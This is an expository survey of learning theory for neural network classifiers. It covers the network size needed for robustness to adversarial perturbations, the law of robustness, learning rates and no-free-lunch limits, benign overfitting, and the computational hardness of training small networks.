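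Robustness also requires a wide first hidden layer. One example is a data set consisting of the origin, with label 0, and the d points that have one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest 0, all with label 1. The gap is 1, so r = ρ/2. If the first hidden layer has m < d neurons, the directions that leave all its weighted sums unchanged form a subspace V of dimension at least d − m. The squared distances from the d points to V add up to at most m, so at least one of the points is within √(m/d) of V. If √(m/d) < ρ, some point within r of it and some point within r of the origin differ by a vector in V. The network then gives both the same label, whatever its later layers do, although they need different labels. The first hidden layer must therefore have at least ρ²d neurons.

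The argument also works when distance is measured as the largest difference in any coordinate. A ratio of 0.3 in 3,072 dimensions requires about 270 neurons. This number is modest, but the requirement rules out the first step of the most compact memorising networks, which is to project all the points onto a line.

Kim and colleagues used the VC dimension to prove a second lower bound, which rises from √N to √(Nd) as ρ approaches 1. For fixed ρ and N > d, the two lower bounds together are of order d² + √N, far below the upper bound of Nd².

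### New inputs can need an exponentially large network

The memorising network above gives label 0 to everything far from its stored points, so it mislabels any new input there whose correct label is 1. Li and colleagues asked how large a network must be to have a low robust error on the whole distribution. Separation between the classes is not enough to keep the network small, even without attacks, because every labelling of a grid with spacing δ, however irregular, keeps the classes at least δ apart. Their main theorem therefore assumes that the classes are linearly separable, which makes classification without attacks easy.

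Let K = 1/δ be a whole number, and consider a grid of K^(d−1) points in the first d − 1 coordinates, with an arbitrary label for each point. The last coordinate is ½ + s for points with label 1 and ½ − s for points with label 0, where s is smaller than the radius r. The points are at least δ apart, and a single neuron that outputs 1 when x_d ≥ ½ and 0 otherwise classifies them all correctly.

An attacker can move the last coordinate to ½, which erases the information this neuron uses. A robust classifier must still label the moved point correctly, using only the other coordinates. If one architecture with W parameters can do this for every choice of labels, it shatters K^(d−1) points. Its VC dimension is at most of order W², so W must be at least of order K^((d−1)/2).

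Li and colleagues also allow a different architecture for each labelling. They embed all the networks with at most M parameters in a single network with order M³ parameters, which weakens the bound on M to order K^((d−1)/6). With K = 10 and d = 784, that is still about 10¹³⁰. Allowing the network to mislabel a tenth of the points does not help much either, because counting the labellings of subsets still gives a VC dimension of at least 0.05·K^(d−1). The radius can also be arbitrarily small, since s can be smaller still.

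The theorem shows only that there is a pair of linearly separable classes that no network below this size can classify robustly. The hard labellings have no pattern in the first d − 1 coordinates. If the label of a grid point depended only on whether its first coordinate was above ½, one neuron could classify the points robustly for a small enough radius. Li and colleagues warn that real data may have structure that their simpler theorem for separated classes leaves out, and the same caution applies here. Their suggestion that limited expressive power explains the poor robustness of practical networks on new images is a conjecture.

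Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, drew a different conclusion from almost the same construction. They used the corners of a cube as grid points and asked how many examples a learner needs. With n examples in ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 7 dimensions, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, at least 63 of every 64 corners never appear in the training set. The labels at those corners are independent of the labels seen, so every method has a robust accuracy below 51 per cent when averaged over all labellings.

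For 50,000 examples, 23 dimensions are enough. The cube then has about 4.2 million corners, and a network with one hidden neuron per corner can represent any robust rule of this kind. In this example, lack of data therefore becomes a problem well before network size does.

Prach and Lampert also found signs of the same difficulty in real images. Some subspaces of CIFAR-10 contain only a tiny part of the variation between images, yet are enough for accurate classification. An attacker can easily erase them, like the last coordinate in the construction. Architectures built for robustness could fit the training images robustly but did much worse on new ones, and more training data reliably helped.

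### Data on a surface

Images may lie close to a surface whose dimension k is much lower than the input dimension d. Li and colleagues proved that, for data exactly on such a surface and under regularity conditions, the exponent in the required network size depends on k·log d instead of d. Their abstract gives the size as exp(O(k)), omitting factors of log d.

The definition of robustness also changes, and now covers only perturbations that stay on the surface. An attacker who can change every pixel freely will usually produce an image off the surface, so the upper bound doesn't guarantee protection against ordinary attacks on images.

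Li and colleagues also proved a lower bound, again for some pair of classes, of order (δ√(d/k))^(−k/2). It grows with k only if δ is below √(k/d). They cite an estimate that k is about 10 for MNIST, which makes √(k/d) about 0.11. The measured gap between MNIST digits is 0.737, so the bound is trivial for that dataset.

### The law of robustness

Another argument for large networks concerns the steepness of the score. In 2021 Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a "law of robustness". As Li and colleagues state it, a network with p parameters that smoothly fits N examples in d dimensions must have a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(Nd/p), up to logarithmic factors.

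The law has three main assumptions:

- The labels contain noise, and the network fits them more closely than the noise level.
- The inputs come from an isoperimetric distribution, or a mixture of such distributions. In an isoperimetric distribution, every function with a small Lipschitz constant is nearly constant on most inputs. Uniformly distributed points on a high-dimensional sphere are an example.
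- The parameters are bounded, and small changes to them change the score only slightly.

The proof is essentially a counting argument. If the inputs are scaled to a length of about 1, a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L varies by only about L/√d over most of them, so the chance that it matches N noisy labels is about e^(−Nd/L²), leaving out constants. A network with p bounded parameters can produce only about e^p distinguishable functions, leaving out logarithmic factors. For one of them to fit, p must be at least about Nd/L², so L must be at least about √(Nd/p), which is the law. With 50,000 examples in 3,072 dimensions, a network with 50,000 parameters needs a Lipschitz constant of at least about 55, and lowering that bound to about 1 takes about 150 million parameters.

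The noise assumption is essential. If two half-spaces are δ apart, a ramp across the gap fits any number of correct labels with a Lipschitz constant of 2/δ and a number of parameters that does not depend on N. The law therefore concerns how many parameters a network needs to fit noise smoothly. Li and colleagues add that the law measures robustness by the training error and the Lipschitz constant, not by the robust error on new inputs. A classifier can also have a large Lipschitz constant and still be robust, if its score is steep only where no attack reaches.

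### A fixed architecture with unlimited data

Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*, argue that standard deep learning makes instability unavoidable. Their Theorem 2.2 states that for certain classification problems, any ReLU network of a fixed architecture is either inaccurate or unstable, although some other network is both accurate and stable. How much this implies depends on the order of the theorem's quantifiers.

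The labelling is chosen first, then the size ε of the allowed perturbation, and then a distribution that suits ε. In one example, the points ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on cut the first coordinate into infinitely many strips, and the label alternates from each strip to the next. The distribution has one possible input per strip, and narrower strips are less likely. The second coordinate is a tiny number s < ε for label 1 and 0 for label 0, and any further coordinates are 0.

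The architecture is chosen after the distribution and can be any ReLU network with at least one hidden layer. Some network with that architecture labels every possible input correctly, because ReLU(x₂/s) equals the label. The amount of data is chosen last and must be large relative to the network's size.

Stability fails because setting the second coordinate to 0 moves the inputs onto a line along which the labels alternate. The true label depends only on the first coordinate, so it does not change. If the hidden layers have widths N₁, N₂ and so on, the network's score has at most M = (N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1)… linear pieces on that line. Once the data include many more strips than M, the network must mislabel some of these points, as in Telgarsky's alternating example. For each mislabelled point, either the network was already wrong on the original input or a perturbation smaller than ε makes it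 wrong. The same perturbation works for all the unstable points that the theorem counts.

The theorem guarantees q unstable points only if the training and test sets together contain at least C(qM)^(3/2) examples, for some constant C. With two hidden layers of 100 neurons, M is 10,201. Guaranteeing one unstable point then requires about 10⁶C examples, and guaranteeing 100 requires about 10⁹C, so the guaranteed share of unstable points shrinks as the data grow. With ten such layers, guaranteeing even one requires about 10³⁰C examples. Practical networks often have more parameters than training examples, and the theorem does not apply to those that do.

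The stable network's size grows with the data, because it has to follow the strips instead of using the second coordinate. For n examples, the theorem guarantees its stability only for perturbations up to order n⁻⁴. For a million examples, the smallest number relevant to the two-layer network, this is about 10⁻²⁴, while one step in an 8-bit image is 1/255. By the midpoint argument, no classifier of any size can be robust at radius s/2 for all possible inputs, because the gap between the classes over the whole distribution is only s.

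Bastounis and colleagues sum up the paradox by writing that stable networks exist "but DL methods do not find them". This is misleading as a statement about training, because the theorem covers every setting of the weights. No training method could find a stable network in an architecture that does not contain one. The result is thus about expressive power, and it leaves open the remedy of choosing a larger network for a larger dataset. (A second theorem in the paper, on networks that exist but that no algorithm can compute, does concern training.)

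The construction shows that a network can classify all its test data correctly by relying on a feature so small that a perturbation can erase it, and that more data from the same distribution may not reveal this reliance. CIFAR-10 has low-variation subspaces, which suggests that such features also occur in real images.

### Rates of learning under attack

The results so far assume that the input determines the label. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, allow random labels and determine how fast the error under attack can fall as the number of examples n grows. They compare it with the lowest ordinary error any classifier could reach. The excess lies between half the sum and the full sum of two quantities:

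- the classifier's ordinary excess error
- the probability that the classifier uses both labels within distance r of an input.

The second quantity depends only on where the inputs lie relative to the classifier's decision boundary.

Let p(x) be the probability of label 1 at x, and let β be its smoothness. Another exponent, α, describes how rarely p is close to ½: the probability that |p(x) − ½| ≤ t is at most of order t^α. This differs from the margin exponent γ, which concerns distance to the boundary. If p is equally smooth in all directions, the best possible worst-case excess is of order

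n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + ψ(r).

The first term is the usual error from learning from n examples, and ψ is the error added by the attack. ψ is r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)) when αβ < 1 and r when αβ > 1. When αβ = 1, it is r, with an extra logarithmic factor if β > 1. If p is smoother in some directions than in others, ψ depends only on the least smooth direction. More data cannot remove this added error, and in the worst case it remains even if the learner knows the distribution.

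The exponent comes from small pockets where the more likely label differs from the one around them. In one dimension, ignoring a pocket of width h adds ordinary error of order h^(β+1), because p differs from ½ by only about h^β there. Giving the pocket its own label creates a boundary, and inputs within r of that boundary become vulnerable, which adds error of order r. A robust classifier should therefore ignore pockets narrower than about r^(1/(β+1)), even though they contain real information.

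This creates a trade-off with ordinary accuracy. For d = 1, β = 1, α = ½ and r = n^(−1/2), the best excess under attack is of order n^(−3/8). It rises to order n^(−1/3) if the classifier must also reach the best ordinary rate. Both tend to 0, and ignoring constants, they differ by a factor of only about 1.8 at a million examples.

These rates assume that inputs can occur everywhere in the cube, with a density bounded above and away from 0. If p crosses ½, some inputs therefore always lie close to the boundary. Separated classes do not satisfy this assumption, so the lower bound ψ(r) does not apply to them.

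### Robust accuracy of image classifiers

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests image classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and also records lower results from stronger attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives averages over the leaderboard's 30 ImageNet models.

| Dataset and largest change per pixel value | Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
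| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best listed | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Best listed | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Average of 30 models | 73.12% | 46.69% |

The CIFAR-10 record dates from 2024, and Bunzel's survey of July 2026 lists no later entry for that dataset. The robust accuracy figures are upper limits, because a stronger attack may find more adversarial examples. Such an attack lowered one CIFAR-10 model's figure from 75.28 to 73.10 per cent.

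Robust training also reduces ordinary accuracy. Bunzel compared the robust models with ordinary networks of the same architecture and found that the robust models' accuracy was lower by an average of 7.9 percentage points in the CIFAR-10 test above and 8.5 on ImageNet.

Overlapping classes do not explain the missing 26 points on CIFAR-10. The ratio of about 0.3 is well below 1, so some classifier is robust on all the images measured. On the leaderboard, one architecture, WideResNet-70-16, reached 57.14 per cent without extra data, 64.20 per cent with a million synthetic images and 70.69 per cent with 50 million. Of two networks trained with 300 million synthetic images, the larger was ahead by only 2.1 points, 73.71 to 71.59 per cent. The comparison is rough because the entries also differ in training method and in the quality of the synthetic images, but it fits Prach and Lampert's explanation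 better than one based on network size alone.

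## From expressive power to correct predictions on new data

Extra training images helped in these tests because training with more examples more reliably picks out a good classifier from those the architecture can represent. Expressive power cannot explain the improvement, since the architecture can represent the same classifiers however many examples there are.

### The Bayes classifier and excess error

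Let p(x) be the probability that an input x has label 1. The Bayes classifier gives label 1 where p(x) ≥ ½ and label 0 elsewhere. It picks the more likely label at every input, so no classifier has a lower error probability. Its error probability, called the Bayes error, is the average of the smaller of p(x) and 1 − p(x) over all inputs. The Bayes error is 0 if the input determines the label.

The excess error of a classifier is its error probability minus the Bayes error. Disagreeing with the Bayes classifier at x adds |2p(x) − 1| to the error probability at x, which is 0 where p(x) = ½ and 1 where the label is certain.

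A learning method takes n random examples and picks a classifier from some family, such as all networks of one architecture. The chosen classifier's excess error has two parts. The approximation error is the excess error of the best classifier in the family, and the estimation error is how much worse the chosen classifier does than that one. The theorems on representation bound only the approximation error. In this section, we assume that the method always finds the classifier that best fits the examples, which real training may not do.

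Suppose the inputs are uniform on [0, 1], with p = 0.2 to the left of ½ and p = 0.8 to the right. The Bayes error is 20 per cent. A hidden layer of K − 1 threshold neurons can cut [0, 1] into K equal cells and label each cell freely. If K is odd, the true boundary runs through the centre of the middle cell, so either label is wrong on half of that cell. The approximation error is therefore 0.6/(2K) = 0.3/K.

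Suppose 45 examples are spread evenly over the cells. The best fit gives each cell the majority label of its examples. In cells away from the middle, that label is wrong with probability 5.8 per cent if each cell has five examples and 20 per cent if each has one.

| Cells | Examples per cell | Approximation error | Estimation error | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 30.0% | 0.0% | 30.0% |
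| 3 | 15 | 10.0% | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| 5 | 9 | 6.0% | 0.9% | 6.9% |
| 9 | 5 | 3.3% | 3.1% | 6.4% |
| 15 | 3 | 2.0% | 5.8% | 7.8% |
| 45 | 1 | 0.7% | 11.7% | 12.4% |

The largest network fits all 45 labels, including the ones that are wrong by chance, and so predicts each wrong label throughout a whole cell. With 405 examples, the best number of cells rises to 27 and the excess error falls to 1.4 per cent. A network with one cell per example would still have an excess error of about 12 per cent.

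### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem limits every learning method, whatever family of classifiers it uses. When inputs are drawn uniformly from any set of 2n points and a fixed labelling determines their labels, every method that sees n examples has an expected error of at least ¼ for at least one labelling.

Caragea and colleagues include the short proof. The examples cover at most n of the points. For any unseen point, the labellings can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only there. Both produce the same examples, so the method returns the same classifier, which is right at that point for one labelling and wrong for the other. Averaged over all labellings, the error at each unseen point is therefore ½, and at least half the points are unseen. With many more than 2n points, the average error approaches ½, as in Prach and Lampert's example.

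A universal family contains a perfect network for each of these labellings, so its approximation error is 0 and all of the error is estimation error. Universal approximation therefore does not guarantee a learning rate that holds for all rules.

Learning can be very slow even when the distribution stays fixed as the number of training examples n grows. Luc Devroye proved in 1982 that for every learning method and every sequence that starts at no more than 1/16 and decreases to 0, there is a distribution with Bayes error 0 for which the method's expected error is above the nth term of the sequence for every n.

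Caragea and colleagues also used the theorem to prove their lower bound on approximation. Networks of a fixed size have a finite VC dimension, so with enough examples they can learn any rule they can approximate. If these networks could approximate every region with a Barron-class boundary to within 1/16 under every distribution, the network with the fewest training errors would have an expected error below ¼ on the 2n points, which is impossible.

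### Letting the network grow with the sample

The error can still tend to the Bayes error for every distribution, but without a guaranteed rate. A method with this property is called universally consistent. András Faragó and Gábor Lugosi proved in 1993 that networks with one hidden layer of k threshold neurons have this property if the method minimises the number of training errors and k grows with the number of training examples n, but slowly enough that k·log(n)/n tends to 0. For example, k = √n meets this condition.

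The two conditions on k make both parts of the excess error tend to 0. Because k grows without limit, universal approximation makes the approximation error tend to 0 for any input distribution. The networks can label n points in only about n^(kd) ways, which is far fewer than 2ⁿ because k grows slowly. The estimation error is therefore at most of order √(kd·log(n)/n), which also tends to 0.

Consistency is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorem. It concerns a fixed distribution as the sample size n grows, whereas the hard labellings in the theorem change with n. A convergence rate that holds uniformly over distributions requires assumptions about the decision boundary and the inputs.

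### From approximation to a learning rate

For regions with Barron-class boundaries and uniformly distributed inputs, Caragea and colleagues used their approximation bound to derive how fast the classification error falls as the number of training samples grows. Their argument has four steps, given here for a fixed dimension and number of boxes, without logarithmic factors.

1. Some network h₀ of their architecture, with about N neurons, has error probability of order N^(−1/2).
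2. The VC dimension V of the architecture is of order N.
3. With high probability over the n examples, the training error and the true error differ by at most ε for every network of the architecture at once, where ε is of order √(V/n).
4. Let h be the network with the fewest training errors. Its true error is at most its training error plus ε. That training error is no larger than the training error of h₀, which is at most the true error of h₀ plus ε. The true error of h is therefore at most that of h₀ plus 2ε.

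The bound is of order N^(−1/2) + √(N/n). A larger N reduces the first term and increases the second, and N = √n makes them equal. The bound is then of order n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many examples in any dimension.

The bound still includes a factor of d^(5/4), where d is the dimension. (The paper's introduction gives d^(3/4), which doesn't follow from its theorem.) For images of 784 pixels, with every other constant set to 1, the bound falls below 1 only after about 3 × 10¹⁴ examples. The result describes how the error shrinks as examples are added, but doesn't predict its size on a real dataset.

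The exponent ¼ can be improved to ⅓, because step 3 allows for noisy labels and the labels here have no noise. A classifier with error probability q classifies all n noiseless examples correctly with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which is tiny once q is many times larger than 1/n. This makes the estimation error of order V/n instead of √(V/n). Balancing N^(−1/2) against N/n gives N = n^(2/3) and an error of order n^(−1/3).

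In *Optimal learning of high-dimensional classification problems using deep neural networks*, Petersen and Voigtlaender (2021) showed that the best exponent for boundaries that are a single Barron-class graph is (d + 1)/(3d − 1), up to logarithmic factors, or about 0.334 for d = 784. No learning method can beat this exponent for all such boundaries. They also proved that suitable ReLU networks with three hidden layers come close to it.

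These results assume that the boundary is the graph of a Barron function. It would not be enough to assume that the score is a Barron function with a bounded constant, because multiplying a score by a small positive number shrinks the constant without changing any label. Petersen and Voigtlaender note that such scores can therefore still produce every labelling of every finite set, and they conclude from the infinite VC dimension that the rules are not learnable. That reason is incomplete, because regions with Barron-class boundaries also have infinite VC dimension but are learnable from uniform inputs. Regions defined by Barron scores differ in that they can approximate every measurable region with arbitrarily small error in volume. We can therefore divide the cube into many small cells, label them at random and repeat the no-free-lunch argument with uniform inputs.

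### Faster rates with a margin

Under the margin condition with exponent γ, and the tube condition, the approximation error falls to order N^(−γ/2). Balancing this against N/n gives N = n^(2/(2+γ)) and the rate that García and Petersen proved for noiseless labels:

error of order n^(−γ/(2+γ)), up to a logarithm.

For γ = 1 this is n^(−1/3) again, for γ = 4 it is n^(−2/3), and for large γ it approaches 1/n. The network should also be smaller when the margin is larger. Ignoring constants, with 10,000 examples N is about 460 for γ = 1 and about 22 for γ = 4.

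Finding the network with the fewest training errors is computationally intractable in general, so García and Petersen minimise the hinge loss instead. For a score f(x) between 0 and 1 and a label y, this loss is 2|f(x) − y|. Every mislabelled example has a loss of at least 1, so a small total loss means few errors. The Bayes classifier also minimises the expected hinge loss over all classifiers.

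García and Petersen tested the rate in 3, 50 and 784 dimensions. In 3 and 50 dimensions, the true boundary was the part of a sphere of radius ½ around the origin where all coordinates are positive, so the distance from a point to the boundary was known exactly. They imposed ten margin exponents between 0.1 and 5 by the same random deletion as for the MNIST zeros and ones. The training sets had 499 to about 120,000 points, and they averaged the results over about 60 repetitions. In 784 dimensions, they used the enlarged MNIST set, with 249 to 8,624 training images and 200 repetitions.

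| Dimension | Growth of training set | Fall in test hinge loss, largest margins | Fall in test hinge loss, small margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 50 | about 240-fold | slightly more than 100-fold | about 10-fold |
| 784 | about 35-fold | nearly 100-fold | about 10-fold |

The measured exponents do not match the theorem. In 784 dimensions, under the theorem's rate, the error should fall 13-fold for γ = 5 and by less than 20 per cent for γ = 0.1, but the measured falls were much larger. The results are still compatible with the theorem, because it gives an upper bound for the hardest boundaries, and a sphere or the boundary between zeros and ones may be far easier to learn.

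Network size also varied with the margin. The networks had hidden layers of 3N, 2N and N neurons, with N = n^(2/(2+γ)) as in the theorem. For the largest MNIST sample, the first hidden layer had about 16,800 neurons when γ = 0.1 and 42 when γ = 5. The simulations therefore cannot separate the effect of the margin from that of network size.

### Optimal rates with noisy labels

Zhang, Shi and Zhou (2025), in *Optimal Convergence Rates of Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, allow noisy labels and avoid the curse of dimensionality by assuming that p has a particular structure. It is a composition of q + 1 steps, and each output of a step is either the maximum of some of the step's inputs or a function of smoothness β that depends on at most d* of the step's inputs. They also assume a limit on how often p is close to ½, with the same exponent α as in the rates of learning under attack.

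Let b = β if β is at least 1, and b = β^(q+1) otherwise, since rough functions become rougher when composed. The best possible worst-case excess error is then of order

n^(−(α+1)b/(d* + (α+2)b)).

The input dimension d does not appear in the exponent. ReLU networks that minimise the hinge loss reach this rate up to logarithmic factors. For β = 2, α = 1 and d* = 4, the excess error falls like n^(−2/5). If a step may depend on all 784 pixels, it falls only like n^(−0.005), approximately.

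As α grows, the rate approaches 1/n. In the limiting case, p stays at least a fixed distance from ½ at every possible input. Since p is continuous, it can cross ½ only where no inputs occur, so the classes are again separated, but now with noisy labels.

Zhang and colleagues motivate the compositional assumption by observing that many natural processes act locally at a sequence of scales. This makes the assumption plausible for images but does not show that d* is small for any particular dataset.

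A 2026 result dispenses with labels altogether in two dimensions. Kim and Ohn (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Neural Boundary Detection from Unlabeled Noisy Images*, consider an image in which the brightness of a pixel follows one distribution inside an unknown region and another outside it. Their method treats pixels brighter than some threshold as if they had label 1 and trains a ReLU network on these artificial labels with a weighted hinge loss. The theorem has three assumptions:

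- The threshold and the weights separate the two brightness distributions, so that bright pixels are sufficiently more common inside the region than outside.
- The density of pixel locations is bounded above and away from 0.
- The region is an intersection of finitely many sets, each bounded by a graph of smoothness β, so it can have corners.

The area that the network mislabels is then of order n^(−β/(β+1)) for n pixels, up to a logarithm, which is the best possible rate. The balancing argument gives the same rate for noiseless labels, since the approximation error for a smooth boundary in the plane is of order W^(−β) for W weights. The artificial labels are noisy, but the probability of each label is bounded away from 1/2, so the noise affects the constants but not the exponent.

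The theorem fixes the threshold and weights in advance, whereas the practical algorithm adjusts them during training. The right network width also depends on β, which is usually unknown. The method did poorly on 65 crops from microscope images of cell nuclei without added noise, because many nuclei fade gradually into their surroundings, which violates the assumption of two brightness distributions. It had lower error than four competing methods at most of the noise levels tested.

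| Assumptions | Error, without logarithms | Increase in examples that halves it |
|---|---|---|
| Barron-class boundary, uniform inputs, four-step argument | n^(−1/4) | 16 times |
| Barron-class graph, uniform inputs, best possible for d = 784 | n^(−0.334) | 8 times |
| Barron-class boundary, γ = 4 | n^(−2/3) | 2.8 times |
| p composed of functions of 4 variables, β = 2, α = 1 | n^(−2/5) | 5.7 times |
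| p a function of 784 variables, β = 2, α = 1 | n^(−0.005) | about 10^59 times |
| Region in a noisy image, β = 2 | n^(−2/3) | 2.8 times |

### Networks that can fit random labels

All these theorems for networks apply only when the network is small relative to the sample, but practical networks often have far more parameters than training examples. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and co-authors showed how badly the usual argument fails for such networks. They trained standard image networks on CIFAR-10 twice, once with the true labels and once with a random label for each image, changing nothing else.

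One of the networks, a small version of the Inception architecture, had about 1.65 million parameters and was trained on 50,000 images. With true labels, it fitted every training image and classified 89.05 per cent of the test images correctly. Without the usual measures against overfitting (random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights), it reached 85.75 per cent. With random labels, it again fitted every training image, but its test accuracy was 9.78 per cent, about what random guessing would achieve with ten classes.

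The random labels make step 3 of the argument for Barron-class boundaries uninformative. That step needs a single ε that bounds the gap between training error and true error for every network of the architecture and every distribution. On randomly labelled images, the training error is 0 and the true error is 90 per cent, so ε must be at least 0.9. A bound that large is correct but useless for the true labels. The observed test accuracy must come from something that the VC dimension leaves out.

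One proposed explanation was that training effectively uses only a small, simple part of what the architecture can represent. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that the experiment counts against this because a simple family of classifiers could not fit random labels, so the training error would have been high. The experiment does not rule out a weaker version, in which training produces simple classifiers when they fit the labels and complicated ones only when the labels require it.

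The puzzle predates the experiment. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) traces it to work by Peter Bartlett in 1996 and reports that there was still no satisfactory explanation.

### Counting the size of the weights

Bartlett's own answer, published in full in 1998, was to measure a network by the size of its weights instead of their number. Consider a sigmoid network with one hidden layer in which the absolute values of the weights of each neuron add up to at most A. With n examples in d dimensions, the error probability is at most an estimate based on the training examples plus a term of order

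A³·√(log(d)/n),

leaving out logarithms of A and n. The estimate is small if the scores are correct by a clear margin on most training examples. The number of neurons does not appear.

Such bounds can distinguish true labels from random ones, because an irregular labelling may need much larger weights. A Barron norm of 22 is enough to separate two half-spaces that are 0.1 apart in 10 dimensions. E and Wojtowytsch cite a limit which implies that functions of that norm match 50,000 random labels with an average agreement of at most 0.35, where 1 is perfect, even if the network has infinitely many neurons.

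With 784 inputs, 50,000 examples and a constant of 1, Bartlett's extra term is below 1 only if A is less than about 4.4. The bound identifies a quantity that can matter more than network size, but it gives no useful guarantee for a network with moderately large weights.

### The choice among perfect fits

When many networks fit the examples, the error on new data depends on which one training finds. In *How abundant are good interpolators?*, Chen and El Alaoui (2026) proved that, among linear classifiers that label every training example correctly, all but an exponentially small fraction have nearly the same error on new data. In numerical comparisons with many more dimensions than examples, gradient descent and a simple linear programme both found classifiers with lower error than most of them. Low error after training is therefore not evidence that a typical perfect fit has low error. The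 comparison covers only linear classifiers, where the set of perfect fits is much simpler than for deep networks.

### Fitting noise harmlessly

A network can fit noisy labels perfectly without predicting much worse elsewhere. In the example on [0, 1], the network with one cell per example had an excess error of about 12 per cent because each wrong label set the prediction for a whole cell. The network with 27 cells for 405 examples can instead be made to fit every label by adding two threshold neurons for each example it mislabels, which change the predicted label only on an interval of length 10⁻⁶ around that example. This raises its excess error by at most 0.03 percentage points.

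*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) proves consistency for a learner of this type. Each input consists of a value z from a finite list, which determines the probability of label 1, and d random bits, which are irrelevant to the label. The learner returns the stored label for any training input, and for any other input it takes a majority vote among the training examples with the same z. The probability that some two of n training inputs are identical is at most n²/2^(d+1), which is below 10⁻¹⁰ for 50,000 examples and 64 bits, so the learner almost certainly fits every noisy label. A new input matches a stored one with probability at most n/2^d. Almost all predictions on new inputs therefore come from the vote, and the error tends to the Bayes error as n grows, if d grows fast enough.

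This learner separates memory from prediction by design, whereas a network is not explicitly trained to do so. In linear models, the separation can arise without being built in. According to *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026), researchers have proved that linear regression with the smallest weights that fit noisy data exactly can still predict well, under explicit conditions on the input distribution. The noise mostly affects the weights along directions in which new inputs hardly vary. Replacing one training example can then change the fitted function noticeably but barely change its average error, so arguments that derive good predictions from the function's stability under such replacements do not apply.

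*Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (2025) proves a similar result for classifiers whose boundary need not pass through the origin. The bias term adds requirements on the dimension, which are strictest when the labels are noisy. Neither these theorems nor the stored-label construction applies to the Inception network, so they do not predict its 89 per cent test accuracy.

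## Whether training finds a classifier that exists

The learning rates above assume that training returns the network with the fewest errors or the smallest loss on the examples. This assumption can be false for three reasons. Good weights may exist but take any algorithm too long to find. Gradient descent may fail on a problem that another algorithm solves quickly. And in some cases, an algorithm that can read the training data only approximately cannot compute the best network's outputs, however long it runs.

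### Training three neurons

*Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (Blum and Rivest, 1988) considers a network with d binary inputs, two hidden threshold neurons and one output threshold neuron. It proves that deciding whether some weights fit a given set of labelled examples is NP-complete. An algorithm that always decided this in polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by a power of the input's size) would also solve the travelling salesman problem and many other well-known hard problems in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

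The proof translates another NP-complete problem, set splitting, into a training set. In set splitting, d elements must be divided into two groups so that neither group contains all of any listed subset. For example, with three elements and the subsets {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the elements become the points (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), each with label 0. The origin and the points for the two subsets, (1,1,0) and (0,1,1), get label 1.

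The groups {1, 3} and {2} solve the splitting problem and also determine the hidden neurons' weights. One hidden neuron switches on where −x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃ ≥ −½, so it rejects elements 1 and 3. The other switches on where 3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ ≥ −½, so it rejects element 2. Both accept all the label-1 points, so the logical AND of their outputs fits the data.

Conversely, suppose the AND of two neurons fits such a training set. Each element's point is rejected by at least one neuron, so we can assign every element to a neuron that rejects it. If one group contained a whole subset, its neuron would satisfy wᵢ + b < 0 for every element i of the subset, and b ≥ 0 because it accepts the origin. Adding these inequalities shows that the neuron would also reject the subset's point. But that point has label 1, so neither group contains a whole subset, and the two groups solve the splitting problem. Six more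 points in three extra dimensions ensure that the output neuron can fit the data only by acting as an AND.

Blum and Rivest left the case of sigmoid neurons open. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021) credits Jones with what appears to be the first hardness proof for a continuous activation function, in networks with two hidden sigmoid neurons. For ReLUs, *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018) proved that minimising squared error is NP-hard (at least as hard as the NP-complete problems) even for a single neuron. With two ReLUs, the problem is NP-hard even when a perfect fit exists.

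These proofs need many input dimensions, but training can also be hard in low dimensions. Froese and Hertrich (2023) proved in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* that fitting target values at n points in the plane with one hidden layer of k ReLUs is NP-hard if k can grow with n. If k and the dimension d are both fixed, a known algorithm finds the exact optimum in roughly 2^k·n^(dk) steps. This is polynomial in n, but is about 10⁶³ for ten neurons and 1,000 points in the plane.

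### What worst-case hardness leaves open

NP-hardness concerns the worst training sets, so an algorithm could still be fast on all the sets that arise in practice. The results also depend on the network being small. Froese and Hertrich assume that it has fewer hidden neurons than there are training points. With as many neurons as points, the memorising network that projects the points onto a line can be built without searching for weights.

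A different encoding of the inputs can also make a hard problem easy. Blum and Rivest proved that training stays NP-complete if the output neuron computes XOR and the inputs can take three values. Such a network outputs 1 when its two hidden neurons disagree, which happens where the product (w·x + b)(v·x + c) is negative. Ties are an exception, but a small change to the biases removes them. The product is a weighted sum of the inputs and their pairwise products. A single neuron that receives the inputs and these pairwise products can therefore fit any examples that the network can, and linear programming finds its weights in polynomial time.

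Some hardness results hold even when the learner may output any kind of classifier. Zhao describes one for intersections of d^ε half-spaces, where ε is any positive constant. A threshold network with one hidden layer can represent each of these regions exactly, but if certain problems about short vectors in lattices are hard, no efficient method learns all of them. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) reviews similar results for logical circuits. Circuits that compute pseudorandom functions are hard to learn even when the inputs are uniformly distributed and the learner can choose which inputs to have labelled.

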